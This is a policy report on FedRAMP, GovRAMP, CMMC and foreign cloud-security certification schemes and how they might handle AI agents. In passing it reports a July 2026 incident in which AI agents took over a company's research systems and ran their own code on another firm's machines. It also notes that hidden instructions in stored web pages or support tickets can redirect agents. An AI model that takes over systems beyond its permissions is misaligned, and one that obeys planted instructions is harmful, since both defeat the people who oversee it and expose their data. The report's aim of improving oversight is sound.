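FedRAMP's F5 instructions, *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025), made a serious mistake by telling agencies to treat silence as a sign that a provider was not affected. FedRAMP's messages had failed to reach providers only weeks earlier, and a provider that never saw this one would have looked as safe as one that had checked its devices. FedRAMP's *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems* (2026) corrected this by requiring every provider to report, even if it had no affected systems.

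In April, providers had to look for signs of a break-in before patching. FedRAMP (2026) told them to cut the power to affected firewalls, because malware on them could survive an ordinary restart. A provider that only installed the update could have reported the device as patched while an intruder was still on it.

Providers had between about a day and a week to patch in these emergencies, so their responses would be valuable evidence of how fast they can act. FedRAMP's list of public notices has results for the July test but none for the real emergencies. It also has no results from a second quarterly test, although FedRAMP counts the July test as the third. FedRAMP plans to add providers' response times to the Marketplace over the next year. The most useful figure for agencies would be how long each provider took to patch in a real emergency.

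### From corrective action to revocation

FedRAMP usually starts with a corrective action plan explaining how and when the provider will fix a problem. If that fails, FedRAMP can warn agencies, name the provider publicly and finally revoke its certification. *RFC-0026 Clarifying CA-7 Continuous Monitoring Expectations for Rev5 Providers*, a March 2026 FedRAMP proposal, set out a detailed version of this process for providers on the older monitoring process. Under the proposal, a provider would fail in any month it did not hold its meeting with customers or share the required security information.

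| Failure | What would happen |
|---|---|
| First | The provider submits a corrective action plan and gets a month to carry it out. FedRAMP notifies all agencies. |
| Second | The provider updates the plan. FedRAMP notifies agencies again. |
| Third | FedRAMP also marks the service as in remediation on the Marketplace and publishes a summary of the failures. |
| Fourth | FedRAMP tells agencies that revocation is pending. |
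| Fifth | FedRAMP revokes the certification and removes the service from the Marketplace for at least six months. The provider then needs a full new assessment to return. |

A provider would clear its record by going 12 months without a failure.

Under this proposal, a provider could withhold security information for months before losing its certification. The inbox rules are much stricter. In July, FedRAMP gave services 29 days from its first email to respond before it would revoke their certifications. Some of the difference is justified because answering an email is easier than running a monitoring program, but a provider that hides its open flaws for four months puts customers in more danger than one that misses a test message.

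The proposed steps also punish failures to report, which are easier to prove than poor security. A provider that held every meeting and shared every scan would not reach the first step, however bad the scan results were. The March 2027 deadline, after which FedRAMP will revoke certifications over the new vulnerability rules, has largely the same weakness because most of the time limits in those rules are only recommendations.

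It is hard to tell how often FedRAMP has revoked a certification for a security failure. It issued 20 public notices between February and December 1, 2026, and none announces such a revocation in its title or summary. One notice names ten providers that faced revocation after failing to answer email, and no later notice is about what happened to them. FedRAMP may still revoke certifications over security without a public notice, and a provider in trouble may prefer to withdraw.

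Outsiders may soon be able to count how many services FedRAMP places under corrective action and how many certifications it revokes. In July, FedRAMP added a "FedRAMP Certified (In Remediation)" status to the Marketplace, a clear label for services under a corrective action plan, and a history of each product's certification. The histories will be most useful if FedRAMP keeps them online after removing a product, because otherwise the record of a revocation could disappear with the listing.

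### Hundreds of services now, thousands later

FedRAMP (2025) says the program was "operating in crisis" in October 2024. Only slightly over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years, and the final step was taking more than a year. The July test covered 662 services, so the program has grown quickly since then.

FedRAMP wants agencies to be able to choose from "many thousands" of services, mostly through 20x. By early November 2026, it had granted only eight certifications under the full 20x rules, and nearly 100 more products were in process. Will reports that FedRAMP took over 17 months from announcing 20x to grant the first Class A certification.

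Individual decisions can now be fast. *Files.com Is Now FedRAMP Certified*, a 2026 post by the file-sharing company Files.com, reports that FedRAMP granted the company Class A certification 23 days after applications opened. But Class A relies on a review someone else has already done, so this is a poor guide to how long a Class C review will take.

Besides reviewing new applicants, FedRAMP has to deal with providers it has already certified. Pilot providers must move to the full 20x rules, and FedRAMP has threatened to revoke their certifications if they do not show progress. On December 1, FedRAMP announced plans to close out all remaining Rev5 certifications. Hundreds of services will then need a new certification or have to leave the program, while FedRAMP continues to monitor them and accept newcomers.

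FedRAMP has few people for this work. In April 2026 it was preparing to hire a group of cybersecurity staff for two-year terms. They should help with the immediate backlog, but they may leave just as they have learned to recognize a bad answer. FedRAMP's leadership has also been unsettled. Robles (2026), in *GSA to reinstate FedRAMP director, taps Treasury CIO for 3 roles*, reported in August on the director's return during a string of personnel changes at GSA.

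The number of reviewers FedRAMP needs depends heavily on how long each review takes. If it had to review 2,000 services in a year and each reviewer had 1,600 working hours, it would need roughly 50 reviewers at 40 hours per service. It would need about 600 at 480 hours, the time its staff spent on Microsoft's GCC High before ending the first review. Most services are much simpler than GCC High, and automated evidence should shorten the routine parts of a review, such as confirming that 400 machines passed their checks. A person may still have to ask about the package server.

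FedRAMP could let software handle most of the routine results and have its most experienced reviewers examine a few services in depth each month. If it picked those services at random, including ones it had already certified, no provider could count on avoiding an in-depth review.

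## What do state, defense and foreign schemes show?

FedRAMP is one of several schemes for checking the security of companies that hold government data. Many American states use a nonprofit program called GovRAMP, the Pentagon has separate rules for cloud services and for contractors, and Britain and Germany run quite different schemes. None is known to require the isolation of AI agents, but they have tried measures that such a requirement might rely on, including firm deadlines, self-assessment and disclosure forms. There are also some figures on whether certified organizations suffer fewer breaches.

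### GovRAMP

GovRAMP, called StateRAMP until 2025, reviews cloud services for state and local governments and public universities. It is a nonprofit membership organization, according to GovRAMP's *Continuous Monitoring*, and providers pay it for membership and report reviews. In April 2026 GovRAMP (2026) named eleven states among its users, including Arizona, Massachusetts, North Carolina and Texas.

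Each state decides how much a GovRAMP status counts. The North Carolina Department of Administration (2026) accepts a bid only if the product is "engaged" with GovRAMP or FedRAMP, unless the state instructs otherwise. Vendors have until April 1, 2027 to meet this requirement. "Engaged" presumably includes products still working toward a status, so it requires less than certification.

GovRAMP has four verified statuses. For the lowest, Core, GovRAMP staff review the provider's controls once a year and its monitoring reports every quarter. The other three, Ready, Provisionally Authorized and Authorized, require an independent assessor and monthly reports. Providers with either of the two highest statuses also undergo a yearly penetration test, which is announced, so their staff know when to expect the attack.

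GovRAMP relies heavily on FedRAMP's work. It uses the same SP 800-53 catalog and many of the same assessors, and its Fast Track lets a provider submit a security package it prepared for FedRAMP. FedRAMP reuses less of GovRAMP's work. It has accepted GovRAMP reviews for Class A since July, but GovRAMP is still asking for a fast track into the rest of the federal program.

GovRAMP does not appear to have adopted FedRAMP's new vulnerability rules, based on the changes it published through late July. GovRAMP's *Continuous Monitoring Guide and Escalation Process* (2026), which its board adopted on June 1, gives providers 30 days to fix high-risk flaws, 90 days for moderate ones and 180 for low ones. The board acted nine days before CISA issued the directive that led FedRAMP (2026) to speed up its own rules. GovRAMP must review its guide at least once a year, so states may be using the older limits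 until mid-2027.

GovRAMP's time limits for fixing flaws are long, but providers must meet them, while FedRAMP only recommends most of its limits. In practice, GovRAMP tolerates some lateness. It commits to opening an inquiry only when the number of high-risk flaws more than 30 days old reaches five or 5% of the provider's inventory, whichever is greater. Read literally, this rule lets a provider with 400 machines have 19 overdue high-risk flaws without reaching the threshold.

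Another GovRAMP threshold could discourage providers from looking for flaws, as FedRAMP's reporting rules might. GovRAMP opens an inquiry if a provider reports 20% more distinct vulnerabilities than its yearly baseline, or ten more, whichever is greater. A provider that started using a strong AI model to search its own service for flaws would probably exceed this threshold within days, and it would have to justify any request for a new baseline.

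In an emergency, GovRAMP's director can use a "data call" to tell providers to check for a particular flaw on a shorter schedule, based on CISA's guidance. A state could therefore benefit from CISA's faster deadlines for the worst flaws even though GovRAMP has not changed its ordinary deadlines.

GovRAMP has done more than FedRAMP to find out which products contain AI. In July, GovRAMP (2026) published a form on which providers describe their AI features, list the outside models they use, and state whether administrators can turn the AI off and whether they can see when someone has used it, for example through audit logs. The form has no question about whether an agent has its own identity, which tools it can use or which actions need a person's approval. GovRAMP asks for answers of under 500 characters and does not intend the form as a full compliance tool. It also marks products that contain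 AI on its public lists. *Asking Your Providers About AI* (GovRAMP, 2026) offers governments follow-up questions but no guarantee of security.

The June monitoring guide does not mention AI, but GovRAMP may adopt binding AI rules later. Its *AI Security Task Force* includes a plan to treat generative AI as a "significant change", which a provider would have to report in advance, and to develop AI overlays for the control catalog in line with NIST's unfinished ones. Many of the task force's approximately one hundred members work for companies that would have to follow the rules, including Microsoft and BeyondTrust, although a council of state officials sets the task force's direction.

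### What can a state scheme enforce?

GovRAMP has no legal power over anyone, so its sanctions depend on its contracts with providers and on what states do with its lists. It can require a corrective action plan, suspend a product's status, or revoke that status and remove the product from the list. The public list shows suspensions but not corrective action plans, so a government learns of a plan only if the provider has given that government access to its reports. In the guide's list of violations, missing a payment leads to the same first step as deliberately hiding known flaws. Treating the two alike is understandable for an organization that depends on fees, but it puts little weight on honesty.

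Texas Senate Bill 475, passed in 2021, created TX-RAMP and barred state agencies from signing or renewing a contract for covered cloud services unless the vendor complies. The requirement also applies to public universities and community colleges. TX-RAMP has two certification levels, depending on how sensitive the information is, and it accepts a FedRAMP or GovRAMP status in place of its own review. Providers without either status answer the state's security questionnaire, and state staff check the answers.

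The Texas law is harder to ignore than a GovRAMP listing because an agency official cannot decide that a popular product is worth the risk. But it works mainly when a contract is signed or renewed. If a provider starts neglecting its patches a month after signing a three-year contract, the ban on renewal won't apply for almost three years, and until then the agency has to rely on the terms of the contract.

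States can demand extra evidence from a certified provider more easily than federal agencies can. A federal agency's head or a delegate must first sign a determination, while GovRAMP lets each government decide whether to add monitoring requirements. Massachusetts or Arizona could require separate identities and logs for AI agents in its next contract, without waiting for GovRAMP or NIST. A large provider might refuse a small state, but it would find it harder to refuse several states asking for the same thing.

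### The Pentagon's extra rules for cloud services

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, adds its own requirements to FedRAMP's. It sorts cloud services into impact levels 2, 4, 5 and 6. Level 2 covers public and less sensitive information, and FedRAMP's moderate certification is mostly enough. Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified, such as technical drawings of military equipment. Level 5 covers more sensitive information of this kind and national security systems, and Level 6 covers information classified up to secret. The Defense Information Systems Agency reviews a service and grants a provisional authorization, which each military customer can rely on when deciding whether to use the service.

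At the upper levels, the department restricts where providers keep its data and who can work on the systems. It also routes traffic through gateways it controls and requires providers to keep its work separate from that of ordinary commercial customers. The gateways would help against AI attackers by giving defenders one place to cut a service off. Separation, which FedRAMP's 20x indicators leave out, would make it harder for an AI agent that has taken over a commercial customer's account to reach military data.

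Congress tightened the staffing rules after the reports about Microsoft's engineers in China. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*, a summary for contractors, recommends verifying the citizenship of everyone who works on the Defense Department's cloud contracts. Citizenship rules don't specify what an AI agent may do if it takes over the engineers' maintenance work. An agent run by a trusted American engineer can still follow an instruction that a foreign attacker hid in a support ticket.

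### CMMC

The department has a separate program, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), for the contractors that build its equipment and provide its services. CMMC checks whether they protect government information on their own systems. According to the Department of War's *About CMMC*, Level 1 contractors must meet 15 basic requirements and assess themselves every year. At Level 2, which covers controlled unclassified information, contractors must meet 110 requirements from NIST's SP 800-171, assess themselves every three years, and confirm each year that they still comply.

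The 110 requirements include fixing flaws "in a timely manner" but set no number of days. One contractor could take this to mean two days and another two months, and both could give themselves full marks.

Phase 1 of the program, with self-assessments only, began in November 2025. Phase 2 would have required many contractors to pass an outside assessment from November 10, 2026, but the department suspended it on July 13. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said this was mainly because the costs were driving small companies away and there were too few assessors to finish the work by November (Lopez, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, 2026). SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) cites an estimate of more than $7 billion in compliance costs for small businesses.

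The program had too few assessors. In May, Host (2026) reported in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* that there were only about 100 and that experts thought the program needed thousands. The department had estimated that more than 75,000 companies would eventually need an outside assessment at Level 2, or about 750 for each assessor. The phases were meant to spread this work over several years, but the assessors would still have had long waiting lists.

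The cost argument is weaker because it combines the cost of assessment with the cost of decent security. The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments. *CMMC Pause*, a post by Hive Systems, which sells CMMC services, describes a Federal News Network investigation based on internal summaries of 997 of them. Contractors often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and confusion over which information they had to protect. Some also mentioned the price of outside assessments. Contracts had required many of these security measures for years before CMMC, so suspending the assessment doesn't remove their cost unless companies had been skipping them.

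Davies defended the suspension partly by pointing to AI. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026), she says "compliance doesn't equal security" and that companies need continuous protection against attacks of unprecedented speed and scale. She is right that an assessment every three years is a poor defense against attackers who work in hours. But for now the department has replaced that assessment with a self-assessment every three years and a limited number of government checks, which has the same weakness and is less independent.

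Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reported in August that contractors' self-assessment scores had reached a record high while the contractors themselves questioned the scores' accuracy. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, found a similar pattern in surveys by Kiteworks and CyberSheath. Both firms sell compliance products or services, so they gain if contractors feel unprepared.

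Self-assessed scores can be very wrong, as a fraud case against the defense contractor MORSECORP showed. The company reported a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110, but an outside consultant later calculated −142. The company took almost a year to correct the official record, and in March 2025 the Justice Department announced a $4.6 million settlement. The threat of such cases can make self-assessments more honest, but the government usually needs an insider or an outside reviewer to discover a false score.

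The department has not decided what comes next. The task force had 60 days to review the program, and Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. According to Hive Systems, these include clearer marking of sensitive information, credit for work done under other security schemes and possibly a narrower restart of Phase 2. The department had not approved any of them at that point. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) told contractors to expect the government to remove outside certification from existing contracts. Many contractors are continuing with certification anyway. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a survey by Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments, either had a Level 2 certification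 or were still working toward one.

### The missing AI security framework

In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, Congress ordered the Defense Department to write security rules for AI. Section 1513 calls for a cybersecurity framework for the department's AI technology, with requirements tailored to costs and benefits, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* says the requirements will apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host covered AI for the department. Congress set no date for the requirements to take effect, but it told the department to plan a timeline and report on its progress by June 16, 2026.

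There is no public sign that the framework is finished. Section 1512 separately required a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days and a review of current practices by August 31. Three weeks before the review was due, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described it as still to come. In October, Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* on a proposal for new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

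The framework could become the first binding American rule on securing AI agents, since the department can write it into contracts. But the department would need people to check compliance, and it has just suspended a program partly because it had too few. CMMC started with a provision in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020, so AI contractors may have years before they face an assessment.

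### Three foreign approaches

Britain's Cyber Essentials is the simplest of these schemes. It began in 2014 and covers five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, control of user accounts and protection against malware. The NCSC owns it, and a company called IASME runs it. To be certified, an organization answers a questionnaire, which an outside assessor reviews. It renews the certificate every year. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests the organization's machines. The British government requires a certificate for some contracts, mainly those involving personal or sensitive information.

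An organization must install updates for critical and high-risk flaws within 14 days of their release. This is longer than the shortest deadline FedRAMP recommends, but the severity ratings come from the software maker or a public scoring system, so the organization can't give itself more time by rating its own flaws as harmless. The rule is simple but wastes some effort, because a flaw that nobody can reach has the same deadline as one on a public website, where two weeks may be far too long.

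Germany's C5, from the federal cybersecurity agency BSI, works more like a financial audit. A provider describes how it meets a catalog of cloud security criteria, and an auditor reports on whether the description is accurate. In the more demanding type of report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months. There is no official certificate. The auditor lists deviations, and customers decide whether they can accept them. This gives customers more detail than a pass or fail would, but they have to read the report, and many American agencies do not read FedRAMP's. In many cases, German federal agencies and health care organizations must use services that have a C5 report, so a provider with a bad report can lose customers.

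The EU has tried for years to create a common cloud certification. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published a draft in 2020 with three levels of assurance. The plan stalled in a political dispute over whether the top level should require providers to be immune from foreign law, which would have shut out Amazon, Google and Microsoft or forced them to restructure. France wanted this requirement, while other governments feared losing access to the leading services. Rules on patching and logging were much less controversial, but they have also been delayed because they were in the same document.

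| Scheme | Who must comply | Patch deadline | Who checks | Main sanction | Rule on AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Providers that want federal certification | Recommended limits from 12 hours to 192 days | Paid assessor and FedRAMP staff | Public notice or revocation | None |
| GovRAMP | Providers selling to governments that require it | 30, 90 or 180 days | GovRAMP staff, plus a paid assessor above Core | Suspension or removal from the list | None, but a form for disclosing AI |
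| TX-RAMP | Cloud providers selling to Texas agencies and public colleges | None in the law | State staff, FedRAMP or GovRAMP | No new or renewed contract | None in the law |
| Defense cloud levels | Providers that hold the department's data | Builds on FedRAMP's | Paid assessor and the department | Loss of authorization | None known |
| CMMC | Contractors with nonpublic government information | "Timely" | The contractor, with some government checks | Lost contracts or a fraud case | None; separate AI framework pending |
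| Cyber Essentials | Bidders for some British government contracts | 14 days for critical and high-risk flaws | Outside assessor | No certificate | None known |
| C5 | Many providers to German agencies and health care | Set by the provider | Paid auditor | A deviation that customers can read | None known; an AI catalog from 2021 predates today's agents |
| EU cloud scheme | Nobody yet | Not in force | Not in force | Not in force | Not in force |

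### Do certified organizations have fewer breaches?

FedRAMP has no data to answer this question, but other schemes have published figures. In the best-known example, the British government has cited a finding that organizations with Cyber Essentials make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims than uncertified policyholders. The figure usually appears without the number of policies or claims, so outsiders cannot calculate a margin of error or check whether the two groups were similar in size and industry.

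Its main bias is that careful organizations may be more likely to get certified. Suppose certification has no effect on breaches, and that 500 companies are careful, with a breach rate of 1% a year, while another 500 are careless, with a rate of 5%. If 80% of the careful companies and 20% of the careless ones get certified, there will be 9 breaches a year among the 500 certified companies and 21 among the 500 uncertified ones. The certified group will have 57% fewer breaches only because more of its companies are careful.

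Some of the 92% gap is probably a real effect of certification, however, and not just selection. If certificates had no effect, the most careless companies would need to file claims at least 12.5 times as often as the most careful ones, even if all the careful ones were certified and none of the careless ones were. Differences that large are possible, particularly between companies of very different sizes. Claims are also an imperfect measure of breaches, because some small British organizations that get insurance automatically with their certificate may forget they have it and never file a claim.

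A 2015 Lancaster University study avoided the selection problem by testing the controls instead of comparing companies. The researchers took 200 known vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet with widely available tools, and examined what would happen in typical small-company networks with and without the five protections. The protections stopped or weakened nearly all of the attacks. This is good evidence that they work against common attacks when an organization applies them properly. The study did not measure how many certified organizations do so, and it did not cover unknown flaws or an attacker who can adapt a failed exploit and try again.

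HITRUST, an American company whose certification is common in health care, reported in 2025 that 0.59% of its certified systems had a breach in 2024. The report had no matching group of uncertified systems for comparison. HITRUST also relies on its customers to report breaches, and it sells the certification whose value the figure is meant to demonstrate. The rate isn't directly comparable with surveys in which a large share of companies report an attack, because those surveys cover whole companies and often count minor incidents, while HITRUST counts only breaches of the systems it certified. For example, if a hospital had certified only its billing system, a theft of records from its email would not count toward HITRUST's rate.

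Certification can also attract untrustworthy companies. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Benjamin Edelman compared websites that displayed a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe with other popular sites. Using ratings from SiteAdvisor, which tested sites automatically for spam and unwanted software, he found that 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the others. TRUSTe's requirements were easy to meet, and a dishonest site had more to gain from a seal than a well-known site that visitors already trusted. Sites with a stricter seal from BBBOnline were slightly more trustworthy than average.

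Edelman's 2006 data cover spam and deceptive downloads rather than break-ins, and SiteAdvisor's tests could misjudge a site. The comparison doesn't show that the seal made any site worse, but it is a useful warning about certificates that are easy to get. TRUSTe's own checks were also unreliable. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised.

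The bias in such comparisons can therefore go in either direction, depending on how hard the certificate is to get. Demanding schemes attract companies that were already careful, while easy ones may attract companies that want a good reputation without earning it. FedRAMP's Class C is probably one of the demanding schemes. A new AI label that providers could get by filling in a form would be closer to the easy ones.

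### Adding AI requirements to a certification

Fixed limits that providers can't reinterpret are the most useful feature to copy from Cyber Essentials. CMMC requires "timely" patching, which lets contractors choose their own standard, and a requirement to isolate agents "appropriately" would do the same. A fixed limit, such as one hour for an agent's credentials, is harder to dispute. It might be too strict for some products, but a scheme can grant exceptions more easily than it can enforce a vague requirement.

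GovRAMP's disclosure form would be a sensible first step if the rule followed soon afterward. An assessor can't test agents that nobody has listed, and a government that knows which outside models a product uses can at least ask better questions. But if a scheme only ever requires disclosure, a provider can report an agent with access to every file and still be in good standing.

The CMMC suspension is a reason to count the assessors before setting a deadline. FedRAMP would need far fewer than CMMC. If a specialist needed 40 hours to test the agents in each of the 662 services that FedRAMP contacted in July, the work would take about 17 people one year, or fewer people if many of the services have no agents. CMMC would need roughly 1,900 people to spend 40 hours on each of 75,000 contractors in a year, so the Pentagon would have to start with the few companies that host its most sensitive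 AI systems.

The European dispute also suggests keeping an AI rule separate from larger arguments, such as which countries' models the government should buy. Officials who disagree about Chinese models can still agree that AI agents should not share passwords.

A new rule would also let FedRAMP collect better evidence than any of these schemes has. FedRAMP could randomly choose half of the providers that run AI agents to follow the rule six months before the rest. The same testers would then attack agents in both groups and count how many planted files they could steal. Careful providers would be equally common in both groups, so a difference would show the rule's effect, and the testers would not have to wait years for enough real breaches. Half of the customers would go without the protection for six months, but FedRAMP already phases in its rules, often for one certification route before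 the other, and random selection would only change who goes first.

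## How much of the problem can federal certification reach?

Even a strict rule on AI agents would apply only inside a provider's assessment scope, the part of its systems that certification covers. The provider sets that scope, and much of its infrastructure can fall outside it. OpenAI, for example, sells agencies a certified version of ChatGPT, but the systems its models took over in July 2026 belonged to its research operation.

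### How providers draw the scope

FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to include everything likely to handle federal customers' data or affect whether that data stays confidential, accurate and available. The second part matters most against an intruder who moves from machine to machine. For example, a package server that stores no federal files still belongs in the scope if someone who controlled it could probably reach those files. The provider must also document how information flows through everything in scope, which Microsoft had trouble doing for GCC High.

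The provider decides what is "likely", and FedRAMP wants the scope to be narrow enough to leave out parts that don't affect security. A narrow scope keeps costs down, but an AI agent may find a connection that engineers dismissed as too unlikely to matter. If they left a system out for that reason, FedRAMP's assessments, automated checks and patching limits don't apply to it. Even inside the scope, FedRAMP recommends but doesn't require that 20x providers apply every security indicator to every part of the service.

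Providers can use suppliers that have no certification. For each outside product or service in scope, a provider has to document how it uses and configures the product, why it needs it, and what it does to limit harm to federal data if something goes wrong. Suppose a certified document service sends agencies' messages to another company's AI model. The service has to explain this arrangement, but the rule does not require anyone to examine the model company's own network. Since November 2, 2026, according to FedRAMP, each service's Marketplace page has listed its outside suppliers and separated the certified ones from the rest. An agency can now see that it depends on an uncertified AI company, but it still has to judge the risk itself.

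FedRAMP also excludes software that a provider delivers to run on an agency's own machines, unless the provider shares responsibility for running it. Its examples include phone apps and "agents", which probably means background programs such as monitoring tools. The exclusion could also apply to AI agents. A provider may include security documents about this software in its package but must mark them as uncertified.

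### ChatGPT and OpenAI's research systems

In September 2025, FedRAMP put ChatGPT on its list of AI services to review first. FedRAMP (2025) cited a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers and demand from more than five large agencies. OpenAI planned to earn a low-level certification by early November. The government was shut down for six weeks that fall, and FedRAMP's Marketplace listing dates the certification to January 9, 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that it had reached the moderate level. The listing now shows a Class C certification from the 20x pilot.

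Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) dates the first certification to January 2025. This is probably a mistake for January 2026, since the government did not announce 20x until March 2025.

The certified product differs from the ChatGPT that most people use. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* describes a version with tighter access restrictions, fewer features and a separate internet address for programs that send it requests. An agency with an ordinary ChatGPT Enterprise workspace cannot convert it and has to move its users to a new one. The certified version offers only chat, and its web search uses stored copies of pages instead of live ones. Stored copies should make it harder for a hijacked model to send data to an attacker's website, but they can still contain hidden instructions.

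Federal customers can also use the command-line version of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which runs on the user's computer and sends its requests to the certified service. OpenAI requires them to use one exact version and an unmodified settings file. FedRAMP covers the certified service but may not cover the program on the employee's computer, because it is installed software. A FedRAMP rule on isolating agents might therefore not apply to the part of the product that runs commands on a government computer.

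OpenAI's research systems were probably outside the certification's scope as well. OpenAI wrote that the July incident did not affect customers' data or how its products worked. If so, the research cluster its agents took over was probably not an easy route to federal data. OpenAI does not describe the scope in its public accounts, but agencies can look it up in the company's documentation portal.

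There is a reasonable case for including such systems anyway. An AI company's research systems produce the models that agencies later use, and an intruder with administrator rights could tamper with a model before its release, so that an agency receives a compromised model even if the service delivering it is secure. FedRAMP's test could cover this if tampering is "likely" to affect the integrity of agencies' data, but a provider could easily argue that it is not. FedRAMP could settle the question by stating that systems used to train or store a model are in scope if agencies will use that model. For systems used only for experiments, it could ask the provider to prove that someone with full control of them cannot reach the certified service.

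The narrow scope also limits which incidents agencies hear about. Providers have to report an incident only if it affects, or is likely to affect, federal customers' data, so by OpenAI's account the July incident would not have had to be reported. An agency that buys from OpenAI would have had to rely on the company's public statements and the press to learn how well the company controls its AI agents.

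Certification does not slow the arrival of new models much either. OpenAI told Nextgov/FCW that it made the GPT-5.6 models available to federal customers one day after their public release on July 9. The day after that, agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's machines, and some of them used GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI offered the models under its existing certification, so assessors had reviewed ChatGPT before these models were available. Fast updates also give agencies security improvements sooner. But a finding that the service was safe with one model may not hold for a model that is much better at getting around its limits.

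### Do other customers benefit?

Federal rules would do far more good if they also improved the products that hospitals, schools and private companies use. Whether they do depends partly on how a provider serves the government.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs GovCloud, a separate set of data centers for customers with strict government requirements. Google instead had its ordinary commercial cloud certified, with extra settings for government customers. OpenAI is somewhere in between, with a restricted configuration of a product it also sells commercially.

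Separate government clouds can fall behind. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced the two models' arrival in GovCloud on August 24, more than six weeks after their public release. OpenAI's own certified service had them in one day. GovCloud serves more sensitive work, so the comparison is not quite fair. AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reported that earlier OpenAI models there had approval at FedRAMP's high level and the Pentagon's levels 4 and 5. A delay of six weeks is mostly an inconvenience for new features but would be dangerous for security fixes.

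In its 2024 memorandum M-24-15, OMB told FedRAMP not to require or incentivize providers to build separate cloud products for the government. OMB reasoned that agencies benefit from the money and attention companies put into their main products, and that other customers benefit when companies build the government's security improvements into those products.

The three defenses would probably spread to other customers to different degrees:

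- **Patches** spread most easily. If a provider fixes a flaw in code that both versions share, it has little reason to withhold the fix from commercial customers. The deadline might still apply only to the government copy.
- **Isolation** spreads if the provider builds it into the product, for example by giving every AI agent its own identity. A firewall rule that exists only in the government environment protects nobody else.
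- **Logs** spread in part. Once engineers have written the code that records an agent's actions, any customer could use it, but the provider may still charge extra for it or keep the records for less time.

Nobody has measured how often security improvements for federal customers also reach commercial ones, and the known cases are mixed. Microsoft gave all of its standard business customers better logs after the 2023 email theft, but because of public pressure, not a FedRAMP rule. BeyondTrust had a certified version of its product when intruders harmed 17 customers of the commercial version, so whatever protected the certified version did not protect the commercial one.

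OMB's position also conflicts with the security argument for separation, which the Pentagon accepts for its more sensitive work. Most civilian agencies would be better served if all customers shared the same code and security team while the provider kept their data strictly separate. Every customer would get the fixes, and a hijacked account would still reach only one customer's data.

The government also has limited buying power to push for changes to a company's main product. Gartner, a market research firm, forecast worldwide spending on public cloud services at about $723 billion for 2025. Most estimates of federal cloud spending in the mid-2020s fall between $15 billion and $20 billion, or roughly 2 to 3% of that total, though the estimates count different things. The federal share of revenue also varies widely by company. A firm that earns a third of its revenue from agencies will redesign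 its product for them, while one that earns 1% is more likely to build a cheap separate version or leave the federal market.

### What certification leaves untouched

FedRAMP contacted 662 certified services in July, which is a good indication of how many there are. Four large groups of risks lie mostly outside these services.

Agencies still run many of their own systems, which they must secure under federal information security law and CISA's directives, but without FedRAMP. Whether FedRAMP covers a product can depend on who runs it. OpenAI runs the certified ChatGPT itself, but it also offers ChatGPT Gov, which an agency installs and manages in its own Microsoft cloud account. FedRAMP is starting to cover a small part of these government-run systems. On November 16, it announced a pilot of new rules for cloud services that one part of the government provides to another.

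Most companies have no federal customers, and many organizations that sell to agencies don't sell them cloud services. In 2025 hackers broke into F5, which makes network devices, and stole code and technical details. Lawfare cited estimates that between 250,000 and more than 600,000 devices exposed to the internet would remain vulnerable if unpatched. FedRAMP told its certified providers to deal with their F5 devices within a week, but it had no authority over devices owned by anyone else. It also couldn't tell F5 how to build the devices, because a network device is not a cloud service.

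Certification also does little about the misuse of a provider's AI. In the 2025 espionage campaign, attackers used Anthropic's Claude as an ordinary paying customer might. An AI company could protect its federal customers' data perfectly while other customers used its models to attack someone else. FedRAMP's security indicators concern the protection of that data, not how other customers use the models.

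Attackers can run openly available models on their own machines, where no provider can monitor them or cut off their access. OpenAI expects such models to soon reach abilities comparable to those behind the July incident. Certification can make targets harder to break into, but it cannot weaken these models or keep criminals from getting them.

### Costs and small companies

Under the old process, a final decision could take almost two years, according to FedRAMP (2025). Consultants commonly quote several hundred thousand dollars to more than $2 million for a first Rev5 certification at the moderate level, plus several hundred thousand a year to keep it. These consultants sell help with the process, and their figures often combine assessors' fees with the cost of changing the product.

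Better figures on the cost of assessments should exist. According to Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, Congress directed FedRAMP in the 2022 Act to collect this information, but FedRAMP has dropped its plan to do so.

No comparable range of prices exists for 20x yet, and the evidence on its speed is limited. ChatGPT took about four months to get its first certification and almost eight to reach the moderate level. That is much faster than two years, but FedRAMP gave OpenAI priority and extra help before and after it applied. OpenAI also has more engineers than most applicants.

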